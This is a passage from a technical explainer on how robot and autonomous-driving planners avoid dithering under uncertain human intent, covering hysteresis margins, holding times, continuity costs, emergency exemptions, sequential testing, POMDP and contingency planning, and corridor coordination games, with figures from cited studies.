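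The distances in the table are best cases, because they assume that every observation after the change of mind favours the new side. In this example only 60 per cent would, so each observation moves the net count by 0.2 on average. A net count of six would then take thirty observations, or three seconds, but two parties five metres apart meet in 2.1 seconds. Even with no margin, the switch would take two seconds on average. Retuning the threshold can't produce a prompt response when the evidence is this weak, so the robot needs a better signal. A decisive sideways step by the person can provide one, because it would take someone who intends to stay on the same side well out of their way. It therefore shifts the odds by a factor much larger than 1.5.

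#### Waiting for confirmation

A simple margin is to switch only if the other side is ahead after each of two consecutive observations. In the five-observation example, "right" is ahead only once, so the robot does not switch. When all observations are equally strong, this rule is identical to the 0.65 threshold, because the observation after a lead of one either restores the tie or extends the lead to two.

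Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, measured the drawbacks of such a rule in a different task. They studied a driving model that writes out its next manoeuvre and plans a path about ten times a second. Their monitor uses a language model to flag paths that do not match the stated manoeuvre. Its designers face the same choice between acting on one reading and waiting for another, although the monitor does not estimate human intent.

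Yu and colleagues tested the rule on 92 cases, 25 of them real mismatches according to human annotators. When a single flag was enough to raise an alarm, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 0.58 and recall (the share of mismatches caught) was 0.88. Requiring two consecutive flags raised precision to 0.88 but lowered recall to 0.60. False alarms fell from 16 to 2, while missed mismatches rose from 3 to 10. Some of those ten may have been caught late rather than missed, because the test scored each alarm at a single moment.

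A combined score that weighs precision and recall equally rose only from 0.70 to 0.71, so whether the second flag is worth waiting for depends on what the alarm triggers. Yu and colleagues varied the strictness of a single flag and concluded that it should be strict when it triggers a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and loose when the response is minor, such as logging the plan for review.

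#### The margin in teb_local_planner

The ROS planner applies its margin to the costs of plans, which also covers near-ties that have nothing to do with the intent estimate. It optimises several paths at once, each passing the obstacles on a different combination of sides, and selects one. Since April 2016 it has had a setting called selection_cost_hysteresis. ROS's *teb_local_planner::TebConfig::HomotopyClasses Struct Reference* gives the rule:

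switch if new_cost < old_cost × factor

With a factor of 0.9, a new path's penalty score has to be more than 10 per cent lower than the current path's. Lowering the factor widens the margin, while a value above 1 favours the new path. According to the release notes, the default settings kept path selection similar to the previous version, which had no hysteresis, so an engineer who wants a margin would need to set one explicitly.

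It is hard to tell from the factor how much evidence a switch will take. Suppose the only cost is that of guessing the wrong side, and let p be the belief in the other side. Staying then costs p and switching costs 1 − p, so the robot switches when

p > 1 / (1 + factor)

A factor of 0.9 gives a threshold of 0.53, which a single net observation exceeds. A threshold of 0.7 needs a factor of 0.43.

Real plans also share costs, such as travel time. If these add 5 to both sides of the comparison, a factor of 0.93 gives the 0.7 threshold. But if the shared cost falls to 1 as the robot nears its goal, the same factor gives a threshold of only 0.55. A percentage margin shrinks as the remaining path gets shorter, so an engineer should test it on short paths as well as long ones. A margin set as a fixed cost difference does not have this problem.

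A margin protects the current plan only while that plan is still among the candidates. In a July 2019 release, teb_local_planner stopped discarding the previous best path when it refreshed the candidates. But keeping old paths can also leave the planner "fixated" on poor alternatives, so it has a setting, selection_dropping_probability, that randomly removes candidates other than the best one in each cycle.

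### Holding a plan for a minimum time

In *teb_local_planner*, IvanV (2018) asked a ROS help forum about a heavy robot that steers by turning its wheels. Near obstacles, the planner alternated quickly between two paths, both apparently safe. The wheels took longer to turn than each plan lasted, so the robot stood still while they turned back and forth. IvanV suspected that sensor noise made the obstacles look slightly nearer or farther away, enough to change the planner's choice between two nearly equal plans. Penalising angular acceleration had no effect. Making the planner consider all obstacles helped a good deal, but the problem persisted when the robot had to pass close to one.

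IvanV asked for stricter conditions for the planner to change its plan. The planner's maintainer, Christoph Rösmann, replied that allowing a switch only when the current path became infeasible would take more work. Instead, he added a holding time, switching_blocking_period, in July 2018. Its default is zero seconds, which leaves existing robots' behaviour unchanged. According to the release notes, it "might reduce oscillations in some scenarios".

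The holding time blocks only switches between paths that pass obstacles on different sides. Rösmann could not tell from IvanV's videos whether the robot's plans differed in this way. If the plans all passed obstacles on the same sides, the holding time would not have stopped the robot from alternating between them.

A holding time limits how often a robot can switch, however noisy its estimate is. With a holding time of half a second, a robot can switch at most five times in the 2.1 seconds it takes two parties to close a gap of five metres. A margin sets no such limit, because large enough noise will keep pushing the estimate across it.

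But the rule does not make a switch more likely to be correct. With a half-second holding time and no margin, the robot in the five-observation example switches to right on the third observation. Two observations later the evidence favours left again, but the robot must stay with right for another 0.3 seconds. It switches once instead of twice, but spends part of the encounter planning for the less likely side. The gap closes by 1.2 metres during the half-second holding period. A holding time therefore works best with a margin, which makes the switch that starts the holding period less likely to be a mistake.

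The holding time should be at least as long as the machine takes to carry out a switch. If IvanV's wheels had needed a second to turn, for example, a half-second holding time would have left the robot stuck.

### Adding a cost for departing from the previous plan

A planner that scores its candidates can include continuity in the score:

total cost = cost of the plan + λ × distance from the previous plan

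The parameter λ sets how strongly the planner favours keeping to the previous plan. A fixed penalty for changing sides acts as a margin. In the corridor, where the loss is p for staying and 1 − p for switching, a penalty of 0.4 makes the robot switch when p exceeds 0.7. A penalty that grows with distance from the previous plan also discourages the path from shifting by a few centimetres in every cycle, which a margin or holding time between left and right would not prevent.

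In *ExecDiffuser*, Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how continuity with the previous plan affects a simulated car's response to hazards. Ten times a second, their planner generates up to eight candidate paths and selects one. They compared a version that ignored the previous plan, one that gave it a fixed influence, and one with a gate that adjusted that plan's influence to the situation.

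| Influence of the previous plan | Plan switching | Delay in responding to a hazard | Hazards handled successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 0.16 s | 91.9% |
| Fixed | 8.8% | 0.31 s | 90.8% |
| Adjusted by the gate | 7.3% | 0.18 s | 93.4% |

The fixed influence cut switching by about a third but nearly doubled the delay. At its average speed of 6.4 metres per second, the car travels about a metre in the extra 0.15 seconds. With the gate, Pei and colleagues got less switching and recovered almost all of the lost time. They trained the gate to favour the previous plan only while that plan was still drivable, free of imminent collision and low in predicted risk. An engineer without a learned gate could approximate this by setting λ to zero whenever the previous plan fails a risk check.

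A badly placed penalty can cause the reversals it is meant to prevent. In December 2016, teb_local_planner gained a strategy for recovering from oscillation, which included a penalty for turning in one direction. Because of a bug, the penalty was active by default, not only during recovery. It applied to only the first part of each path, so the robot's motion departed from the plan, and the planner's frequent corrections produced many reversals. Rösmann fixed the bug in June 2018.

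#### Continuity in learned planners

Engineers can also feed the previous plan into a neural network, which learns during training how to use it. MomAD, the driving planner that Song and colleagues introduced along with TPC (the distance between successive plans), generates 18 candidate paths in each cycle. It finds the candidate closest to the previous plan by Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the other path. It then combines the network's internal features for that candidate with those from the previous cycle, generates a new set of paths and chooses the highest-scoring one, which may still differ from the previous plan.

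Song and colleagues compared MomAD with SparseDrive, the planner it extends, on recordings of real driving. In scenes with turns, MomAD reduced average TPC over three seconds from 0.79 to 0.63 metres, and the share of planned paths that hit something from 0.40 to 0.32 per cent. On the full validation set, which is mostly straight driving, it reduced TPC only from 0.57 to 0.54 metres, and its collision rate was slightly higher than SparseDrive's, at 0.09 per cent against 0.08. For six-second plans in the turning scenes, the collision rate fell from 2.57 to 2.31 per cent. This is a fall of 0.26 percentage points, or about a tenth, although the abstract reports a 26 per cent reduction.

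The planner's choices cannot affect what happens next in a recording, so tests in which the vehicle follows its plans are more informative. On 220 routes in a driving simulator, MomAD raised the share completed successfully from 16.7 to 18.1 per cent, or about three more routes.

In *SanD-Planner*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of one piece of history, the direction in which the previous plan set off, which they call a velocity. Their planner steers a robot using a depth camera. A network takes this direction as an extra input when it generates candidate paths. A separate module then chooses one by its clearance from obstacles, its length and how close it ends to the goal, without using any history.

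They removed this input and tested the planner in two simulated scenes full of obstacles. The robot reached its goal in 86 per cent of attempts without the input and 93 per cent with it. Without it, collisions were frequent near symmetrical obstacles such as pillars. As in the corridor problem, but with no person present, the selected path kept alternating between passing on the left and on the right until the robot hit the pillar.

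Wang and colleagues trained the network with a direction taken from the expert's current path, not from an earlier plan. That direction was always correct, so the network had no training examples in which the previous direction was misleading. The robot's success in two scenes therefore does not show how quickly it would abandon a previous direction that had become wrong.

### Deciding which history to discard

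Old sensor measurements remain true of the time they were taken, but a system's old plans are predictions and may contain errors. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All History Helps* that when a car brakes, stops, restarts or begins to follow another vehicle, the shape of its old path may still fit the road, but the planned speeds no longer fit the situation. A planner that carries those speeds forward may brake too late.

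Their planner, StableDrive, keeps only the plans from the preceding cycle, half a second earlier. It weights each stored plan by its earlier score, and a learned update then determines how much of it to use in the current situation. If the previous frame is missing or belongs to a different scene, the planner does not use its memory. This memory alone reduced the collision rate of six-second plans from 2.05 to 1.83 per cent and TPC from 1.64 to 1.49 metres, compared with their own reproduction of MomAD, but the paths were slightly farther from those of the human drivers (2.58 metres against 2.50). The complete planner, which also uses extra training on the stages of speeding up and slowing down, did better on all three measures.

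Liu and colleagues also assembled 16 scenes with stops, restarts and sustained changes of speed. In these scenes, StableDrive's average collision rate was 1.49 per cent, compared with 3.08 per cent for MomAD. The test is small, with 189 scored moments, so the difference between collision rates of 5.56 and 4.23 per cent for six-second plans amounts to two or three moments.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MomADv2*, give the clearest evidence that careless use of history can be worse than none. They varied only the planner's memory and measured the average collision rate of its plans over one to six seconds:

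| Memory | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92% |
| All recent plans, unfiltered | 1.01% |
| Only plans made under the same driving command (left, straight or right) | 0.89% |
| The same, and only from an unbroken sequence of frames | 0.83% |
| The same, with each candidate matched to the most similar old path | 0.79% |
| Full selective memory | 0.76% |

The first two filters don't require a neural network. When the instruction changes from "straight" to "left", the robot should drop the old plan, which was made for the earlier instruction, along with any margin or holding time that would delay the switch. It should do the same after a gap in the data.

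MomADv2 also stores its plans as they were before memory influenced them. Otherwise each cycle's correction would feed into the next, and a small drift could reinforce itself. The same precaution makes sense for a hand-written departure penalty. If the robot compares each plan only with the last one, a slow drift incurs almost no penalty at any step, however large the total drift becomes.

The best amount of history to keep differed between studies. StableDrive's collision rate was lowest with one past cycle (0.66 per cent, against 0.83 with two and 0.87 with four). MomAD also did better with one past frame than with two. MomADv2, on a different driving test, scored best with four past states (89.9 points out of 100, against 88.2 with one and 87.7 with eight). Differences in the tests and in the filtering may explain why the best length varied. All three planners got worse once the history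 passed some length, so an engineer should test different lengths, starting with a single cycle.

### Exempting emergency actions

Margins, holding times and departure costs all delay a change of plan, and in an emergency they could do the same harm as Uber's one-second suppression of braking. They should apply only when the robot is choosing between plans that are safe. A workable rule has four steps:

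1. In every cycle, check the current plan and its alternatives for collisions, using the latest measurements and no smoothed beliefs.
2. If the current plan passes, apply the margin, holding time and departure cost as usual.
3. If it fails, ignore all three and take the best plan that passes. If none passes, brake.
4. Once the danger is over, require the usual margin and a new holding time before returning to the earlier plan.

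The last step keeps the exemption from causing new dithering. Without it, a barely detectable hazard could make the robot brake and set off again several times.

The check has to look far enough ahead to leave time for the response. A holding time is safe to keep only while

time to contact > holding time remaining + processing delay + time needed for the manoeuvre

Suppose the corridor robot needs 0.8 seconds to step aside, has a processing delay of 0.1 seconds and has just begun a half-second holding time. It should ignore the holding time if its current plan leads to contact within 1.4 seconds, the sum of these three times. At a closing speed of 2.4 metres per second, the gap would then be 3.36 metres. A robot that waited until contact was one second away would have only 0.1 seconds to spare, even if it ignored the holding time at once.

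Pei and colleagues built their planner in much this way. It rejects candidate plans that leave the drivable area or lead to an imminent collision before it compares the rest, and the continuity gate can't override that check. If it rejects every candidate, the car carries out a fixed braking manoeuvre. The check depends on predictions of what others will do, and it wrongly passed plans at a rate of 2.70 per cent overall and 5.14 per cent at intersections with obstructed views.

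With unsmoothed measurements, a flickering detection will sometimes trigger the exemption needlessly. A slow robot can respond in stages. It slows down at the first warning, which does little harm if the warning is false, then uses the next few measurements to decide whether to stop completely or carry on. If it has no time to wait for them, it should brake fully at once.

The engineer should confirm that the exemption works in the installed software. ROS's description of switching_blocking_period mentions no exception for a blocked path, although a 2019 release allowed the planner to fall back on another path when the selected one fails its collision check. To test the exemption, the engineer can make the robot switch sides, then place an obstacle in its new path before the holding time ends. The robot should react as quickly as it does with the holding time set to zero.

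## Deciding whether to commit, wait or look for more evidence

Margins and holding times control how readily an agent leaves a plan. It also needs a rule for adopting one while it is still unsure what the person will do. Suppose a delivery robot and a person approach a doorway that only one of them can use at a time. Let p be the robot's belief that the person will yield. If the robot goes and the person doesn't yield, the resulting conflict costs C. If the robot gives way, it loses time worth D, whatever the person does. Going costs (1 − p)C on average, so the robot should go when (1 − p)C is less than D, which means

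p > 1 − D/C

With C = 100 and D = 5, the threshold is 0.95. A belief that moves between 0.93 and 0.97 changes the decision every time it crosses the threshold, although the person is very likely to yield in either case. A single observation as strong as those in the corridor example, which multiplies the odds by 1.5, is enough to raise the belief from 0.93 to 0.952.

Neither choice is bad this close to the threshold. At 0.93, going has an expected loss of 7 and giving way has a loss of 5. At 0.97, the expected loss from going falls to 3. The difference is only 2 in each case, and a robot that brakes, sets off and brakes again can easily lose more than that. Hysteresis around the threshold would reduce the switching.

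The right threshold depends on how much worse a mistake is than waiting. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also mentions 0.95, as an illustrative probability above which a car might treat another driver's manoeuvre as settled. By the formula, that threshold suits a mistake 20 times as bad as waiting. If C were 10,000, the threshold would be 0.9995, and few intent estimates are accurate enough to distinguish 0.9995 from 0.99. Errors in the belief matter at lower stakes too. If people yield in only 90 per cent of the cases that the robot scores at 0.95, the expected loss from going is 10, twice the loss from giving way. A robot that could injure someone therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on the intent estimate, such as staying able to stop.

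### The value of one more observation

The formula assumes that the robot has to choose now. Usually it can watch for a moment longer and then choose. Let L(p) be the cost of deciding now, which is the smaller of (1 − p)C and D. Another observation costs d in delay and changes the belief to p′. It is worth waiting for if

L(p) − E[L(p′)] > d

where E stands for the average over what the robot might observe. Suppose the costs are in seconds of delay and an observation arrives every 0.1 seconds, so d = 0.1. At a belief of 0.95, deciding now costs 5. The next observation has a 59 per cent chance of favouring "yield", which would raise the belief to 0.966 and lower the cost of going to 3.4. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.927, and the robot gives way at a cost of 5. The average is 4.05, so the observation saves 0.95 and costs 0.1.

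An observation that can't change the decision has no value. If the robot's belief is 0.99, an unfavourable observation lowers it only to 0.985, so the robot would still go. Similarly, the robot would still give way after a favourable observation at 0.8, which raises the belief only to 0.857. However, four favourable observations in a row would raise it from 0.8 to above 0.95, so a robot that looks only one observation ahead can give up too early.

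Looking further ahead leads to a rule with two thresholds, which statisticians call sequential testing. The robot goes when its belief reaches the upper threshold, gives way when it falls to the lower one, and keeps observing in between. The best thresholds for the doorway depend on the penalty for each observation. The table lists them, rounded to the nearest belief the robot can reach from even odds.

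| Cost of each observation | Give way at or below | Go at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.989 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.95 (decides at once) | 0.95 (decides at once) |

At a cost of 0.1 or 0.2, both 0.93 and 0.97 lie between the thresholds, so moving from one belief to the other doesn't change what the robot does. At a cost of 1, waiting is never worthwhile, because no single observation can save more than 0.95. At the lowest cost, a robot that starts with a belief of 0.945 waits for about 15 observations, or 1.5 seconds, on average, which reduces its expected total cost from 5 to 3.2.

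These figures assume that the observations are independent. A robot that counts one sway of the shoulders as several observations will reach a threshold too soon. If the robot reaches the last point where it can still stop, it can no longer wait, and the single threshold of 0.95 applies again. The person may also give no evidence, for example by standing still and looking at a phone. The belief then stays between the thresholds, so the robot also needs a limit on its total waiting time.

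The robot can sometimes get better evidence by acting, just as a software assistant can ask its user a question. Suppose that edging towards the doorway carries a penalty of 1 and that the person's reaction indicates their intention correctly nine times in ten. If the robot's belief starts at 0.945, a favourable reaction raises it to 0.994 and the robot goes, while an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.65 and the robot gives way. The expected total penalty is 2.3, including the 1 for edging forward, compared with 3.2 for watching passively.

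### How different planners handle the doorway

Whether a planner dithers, stalls or probes depends largely on what it assumes about future evidence. The table shows what each planner would do at the doorway with a belief of 0.945.

| Planner | What it assumes about its doubt | Action at 0.945 | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest intention | There is none | Goes | Dithers around 0.5 and takes large risks |
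| Single threshold | It will never shrink | Gives way | Dithers around 0.95 |
| QMDP | It will vanish at the next step | Waits | Stalls and never pays for evidence |
| POMDP | It will shrink as evidence arrives | Edges forward to probe | Needs heavy computation and a good model |
| Contingency planning | It will vanish at a chosen later time | Approaches so that it can still go or stop | Depends on choosing that time well |

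A planner that acts on the most likely intention ignores the stakes. At a belief of 0.6 it goes, even though going has an expected loss of 40 and saves only 5. It switches when the belief moves between 0.49 and 0.51, but not when the belief moves between 0.93 and 0.97.

QMDP works out what each action would cost under each possible intention, then averages those costs using the intent estimate. In doing so, it treats the intention as known from the next step onwards. *SHARP* (2021), which describes a planner for robots and cars that interact with people, calls this assumption optimistic. In the doorway, QMDP expects to wait for one observation, learn the intention, and then either go at no cost or give way at a cost of D. It therefore calculates the cost of waiting as

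d + (1 − p)D

At a belief of 0.945, the estimated loss from waiting is 0.38, far less than the 5 for giving way or the 5.5 for going. The robot waits, but at the next step it is still unsure and makes the same calculation. It goes only if its belief exceeds 0.999 and gives way only if it falls below 0.02. If the person stands still, the robot can wait indefinitely. After ten seconds it will have lost twice as much as it would have by giving way.

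An agent using QMDP doesn't probe either. QMDP scores actions as if the agent will know the intention at the next step whether or not it edges forward, so by that scoring edging forward gains no extra information to justify the penalty for moving.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, such as a person's intention. A planner that solves it accounts for how each action will affect later evidence, so it can calculate that edging forward is worth the penalty of 1. Most realistic problems can't be solved exactly in practice, so planners approximate the solution by simulating many possible futures.

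Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, compared several of these approaches on a simulated motorway. A car had to cross from the rightmost of four lanes to the leftmost within a kilometre, without knowing the other drivers' traits, such as preferred speed and following distance. A run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or drove very slowly. Each planner drove 5,000 runs for each of several trade-offs between safety and success.

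The planner that used only its average estimate of each driver was overconfident. It often reached the target lane but compromised safety to do so. QMDP did better, and the POMDP planner matched or outperformed it. Compared with planners that learned nothing about individual drivers, the POMDP planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half.

The POMDP planner's advantage over QMDP depended on how easily the car could learn about the drivers. When their traits were unrelated, so that a driver's speed revealed nothing about their following distance, the POMDP planner was clearly better. When one trait determined all the others, both planners came close to a planner with perfect knowledge, and so did even the one that used averages. Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that the car did not need to sacrifice performance to gather information. QMDP may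 be good enough where evidence arrives quickly and without that sacrifice, but it is poorly suited to a standoff in a doorway. The simulation also did not let cars reverse a lane change once they had begun it, so it could not show dithering halfway between lanes.

### Keeping both branches open

A contingency planner prepares a separate plan for each intention but makes them share their first segment. It minimises

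Σ b(θ) J(τ_θ)

where b(θ) is the belief in intention θ, τ_θ is the plan for that intention and J is the plan's cost. The steering and speed commands must be the same in every plan until the branching time, when the planner expects to know the intention.

Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the doorway, drives at 1.2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². It needs 0.72 metres to stop, so it can continue at full speed for 1.9 seconds before it has to decide whether to stop. If it slows to 0.9 m/s, it gains another second of observation and reaches the doorway about 0.8 seconds later, ignoring the time it takes to change speed. During this approach, a change in belief from 0.93 to 0.97 changes the weights in the sum and perhaps the robot's speed a little, but it doesn't make the robot alternate between stopping and going.

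*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) presents this approach as a middle ground between ignoring uncertainty and assuming that it will never be resolved. The branching time determines where a planner falls between the two. QMDP in effect sets it one step ahead, while the single threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a branching time that is never reached. With a branching time 15 observations ahead, the doorway robot would put off committing for any belief between 0.30 and 0.984. The upper limit is close to the 0.989 threshold from sequential testing with the same penalty per observation.

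Contingency planning keeps some of QMDP's optimism that uncertainty will resolve. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025), for example, assumes that the planner is certain of the other agents' intentions once the branching time has passed. A robot that keeps recalculating the branching time can stall like a QMDP robot if the evidence never comes. According to Zheng and colleagues, a branching time that designers fix in advance can make a car either overcautious or dangerously slow to react.

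People may also reveal their intentions at different times. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to pass two people crossing a road, the second starting 1.2 to 2 seconds late. Their planner gives each person a separate branching time. To set this time, it predicts when the belief about that person will become nearly certain under each possible combination of intentions, and takes the latest result. Once the first person's intention is clear, the robot can respond to it while keeping its options open for the second.

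They ran 100 randomised encounters with this planner and repeated each with a planner that had a single branching time.

| Measure | One branching time | Several branching times |
|---|---|---|
| Robot passed both people safely | 66% | 94% |
| Average planning time per step | 1.72 s | 0.46 s |

In the 62 encounters that both planners completed, the new planner's use of several branching times also reduced the variation between successive commands by 26 per cent. The planner with one branching time tended to fail either by committing while still too uncertain about the second person or by planning so cautiously that it made too little progress. Even so, it succeeded in four encounters where the new planner failed. In some of the new planner's failures, the robot stopped because its earlier movements had not allowed enough for the second person and had left it no workable path.

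These results come from favourable conditions. Each simulated person had one of the two intentions the planner considered, and behaved as the planner's model of that intention predicted. Planning was also too slow for real use, taking 0.46 seconds for each 0.2-second step of the simulation.

Learned planners can use the same structure. *CoPlanner* (2025), a planner for automated driving, generates several short opening segments and a set of possible futures for each. It then looks for a plan that performs well across all the futures for its opening segment. Zheng and colleagues note that the planner uses a fixed branching time, gives every future equal weight, and doesn't guarantee that a safe plan will still exist at later steps.

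A contingency planner does not necessarily act to find out what a person intends. Lechardoy and colleagues hold the branching times fixed while calculating each plan, so the calculation does not reward a movement that would reveal an intention sooner. Zheng and colleagues describe other tree-based planners that weigh the cost of a path against the information it would yield.

### Commitment as a policy

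All these planners reconsider the situation in every cycle. An agent can instead treat its choice as settled until something specific happens. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of why this is useful. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* explains that, on Bratman's view, an intention is more than a strong desire because it shapes later deliberation. Someone who has booked a trip to New York stops considering other plans for that weekend. Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack built this into a 1988 design for artificial agents. Their agent filters out options that conflict with its current plan, but an "override" makes it consider important ones, though it may still keep its plan.

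Researchers used Tileworld to test how much commitment is useful. Tileworld is a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by filling or reaching them. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold agents, which reconsider only after finishing a plan, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every step. Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the work in a more complex version, with 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, added an adaptive agent that decided for itself when to reconsider.

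| Experiment | Slowly changing world | Rapidly changing world |
|---|---|---|
| Kinny and Georgeff | Bold agents did better | Cautious agents did better when change was very fast |
| Pollack | Commitment helped, but not significantly at the slowest rate | The benefit peaked, then shrank, but never became a disadvantage |
| Schut and Wooldridge, planning takes no time | Bold beat cautious up to a rate of about 28, on a scale of 1 to 80 | Cautious beat bold; adaptive was best throughout |
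| Schut and Wooldridge, each plan takes four time steps | Cautious suffered most | Adaptive scored about as well as bold, with far fewer moves |

Pollack explains the peak by two opposing effects. As the world changes faster, an agent that stops to think loses more time, so commitment becomes more valuable. But faster change also brings more opportunities, and a committed agent misses more of them. In the fastest world every agent did poorly, so there was little difference between them to measure.

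The adaptive agent used a simple rule. It continued towards its current hole if

distance to that hole < average distance to a location / expected number of new holes

If the average distance was 10 steps and the agent expected two new holes to have appeared since it last deliberated, it continued when its own hole was less than 5 steps away. Otherwise it reconsidered. Its commitment therefore grew as it approached its goal and fell as the world changed faster. Schut and Wooldridge also found that the agent committed less when planning took longer, because more could change while it planned.

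Applying these results to robots near people takes some care. In Tileworld, the main drawback of reconsidering is the time it takes, which is hardly a problem for a robot that replans twenty times a second. The robot's main problem is switching plans, which takes time to carry out and can confuse people nearby. People also react to the agent, unlike the holes in Tileworld. The basic finding should still apply, so an agent should commit more firmly where people rarely change their minds and switching is slow or confusing, and less firmly where the situation changes quickly.

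Cariani objects to policies that reconsider after a fixed time, because elapsed time doesn't show whether anything relevant has changed, and proposes that an agent should reconsider when an alternative looks much better on some feature that it can check with very little computation. For an agent in Tileworld, that feature might be the number of points a new hole offers. A corridor robot could check whether the person has stepped more than 20 centimetres sideways, whether someone else has appeared, or whether its path is blocked. If none of these has happened, it would keep its passing side without comparing the two sides again. The list of triggers needs testing, because if it leaves out an important change, the robot will keep its side when it should reconsider.

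### Commitment by degrees

An agent can commit partially to an action. In many robot controllers, a transition such as "reach for the left hand" starts at once and runs to completion before the robot considers another. *Timely Negotiation and Correction of Shared Intentions With Body Motion* (Deimel, 2019) proposes a controller that tracks each transition's progress from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and can slow, stop or reverse it along the way.

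A setting called greediness controls how the robot treats a transition that is under way:

| Greediness | Effect on the transition |
|---|---|
| High (8, for example) | The robot settles early on one of the competing options |
| 1 (default) | It moves partly towards several options before settling on one |
| 0 | It halts |
| Negative | It returns to where it started |

Deimel applies this to a robot arm that picks up an object and offers it to a person's left or right hand. If the person extends one hand, the robot should choose it. If they extend both, either is acceptable and the robot should choose quickly. If they turn or walk away, it should withdraw. The robot can begin reaching towards the likelier hand before it is sure, then watch the response. A correct guess adds no delay, and after a wrong one the robot can redirect the movement or reverse it.

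The controller can also give the two options different greediness. If the person switches hands, a small difference makes the arm slow to turn towards the new hand, while a large one makes it backtrack sharply. A designer could link these settings to the intent estimate, so that a small change in belief produces a small change in movement. The arm could still dither between the two hands if the estimate kept crossing one half. Deimel describes the handover task but reports no measurements of the robot's performance or people's responses.

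### Reversible and irreversible steps

A common objection to committing early is that the robot may be wrong about the person. How serious this is depends on whether the robot can undo what it has done. In the threshold formula, C is the cost of a wrong step, including the cost of backing out if that is still possible. A robot can therefore divide an action into stages and require more certainty for each successive stage. The costs below are illustrative, with the cost of waiting held at 5.

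| Stage at the doorway | Cost if the person doesn't yield | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approach slowly, still able to stop | 10 | 0.50 |
| Enter the doorway, still able to back out | 25 | 0.80 |
| Continue past the point where it can avoid a conflict | 100 | 0.95 |

With a belief of 0.85, this robot can approach and enter, but it should not go past the last point where it can retreat until it has more evidence. Committing to the approach is safe only if the robot keeps checking for hazards and ignores its commitment if it finds one.

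Zheng and colleagues locate the last safe point precisely by defining an inevitable failure set, which contains every state from which no available control can prevent a failure. A planner that detects a hazard only after entering this set has detected it too late. For the robot that drives at 1.2 metres per second and brakes at 1 m/s², the set begins 0.72 metres before the person's path if the person is certain to block the robot. If the robot's sensors and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the set begins another 0.24 metres earlier.

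A movement the robot can reverse may still have lasting effects on other people. A person who sees it approach may step back into someone else's way, or may take its slow approach as a signal to go first. Any estimate of the harm from a false start should include these reactions, which can raise the confidence the robot needs in its guess before it begins even the first stage.

Waiting can be irreversible too. A gap in traffic may close, or a lift may leave. A car that stops on a fast road may endanger the driver behind it. In such cases D is large, and the formula correctly lowers the threshold for going. If D rises from 5 to 20 while C stays at 100, the robot should go at 0.80 instead of 0.95. Where both going and waiting could cause serious harm, the robot has to slow down or leave more space earlier, while it can still do either safely, because a better threshold won't solve the problem.

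## Corridor dances and standoffs, where both sides adapt

A robot and a person walk towards each other down the middle of a corridor. The robot predicts that the person will keep going straight, so it moves towards the window. The person makes the same prediction about the robot and moves towards the window too. Both predictions were reasonable, but they failed because the other party also acted on a prediction. If both now correct in the same way, they meet again at the opposite wall, in what is called a reciprocal dance.

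A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the robot can always predict what a person would do if the robot kept to its current course. Once the robot changes course in response, that prediction no longer applies. The robot needs to predict how the person will respond to its next move, which depends on what the person expects the robot to do.

The robot could try to reason about what the person expects it to do. If it expects the person to step aside, it can go straight. But the person may go straight because they expect the robot to step aside, in which case the robot should do so. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha point out in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008) that the answer can alternate with each added level of reasoning and never settle.

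### The left-right game

Two parties facing each other can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. If one keeps left and the other right, they end up at the same wall.

| | Person keeps left | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps left | They pass | Conflict |
| Robot keeps right | Conflict | They pass |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both ways of passing are equally good, so the only difficulty is to settle on the same one. Suppose the two are in conflict, and in each round each of them switches sides with probability q, independently and at the same moment. The conflict ends if exactly one of them switches. The chance that only the robot switches is q(1 − q), and so is the chance that only the person does, which gives a total of

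2q(1 − q)

In Goyal and colleagues' hallway, a robot and a person who started five metres apart had about three and a half seconds before they met. That is enough time for four rounds of stepping aside if each takes 0.8 seconds.

| Chance that each party switches (q) | Chance that a round ends the conflict | Average number of rounds | Still in conflict after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | never ends | 100% |
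| 0.9 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 6% |

When q is 1, each party responds promptly to the other's last position, and the dance goes on until they stop or collide. Lowering q makes them respond less often, which helps only up to a point. The result for q = 0.1 is the same as for 0.9, because at 0.1 both parties usually stay where they are.

The robot and the person need not behave alike. If the robot switches with probability r and the person with probability p, a round ends the conflict with probability

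r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)

A robot that holds its side has r = 0, so the conflict ends as soon as the person moves. A robot that tosses a coin has an even chance of ending the conflict in each round, whatever the person does. The robot should therefore hold if the person is more likely to move, move if the person is more likely to hold, and toss a coin if it can't tell. This advice fails if both parties follow it and each expects the other to move, because then both hold.

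The hallway robot that never changed sides probably relied on people to step around it.

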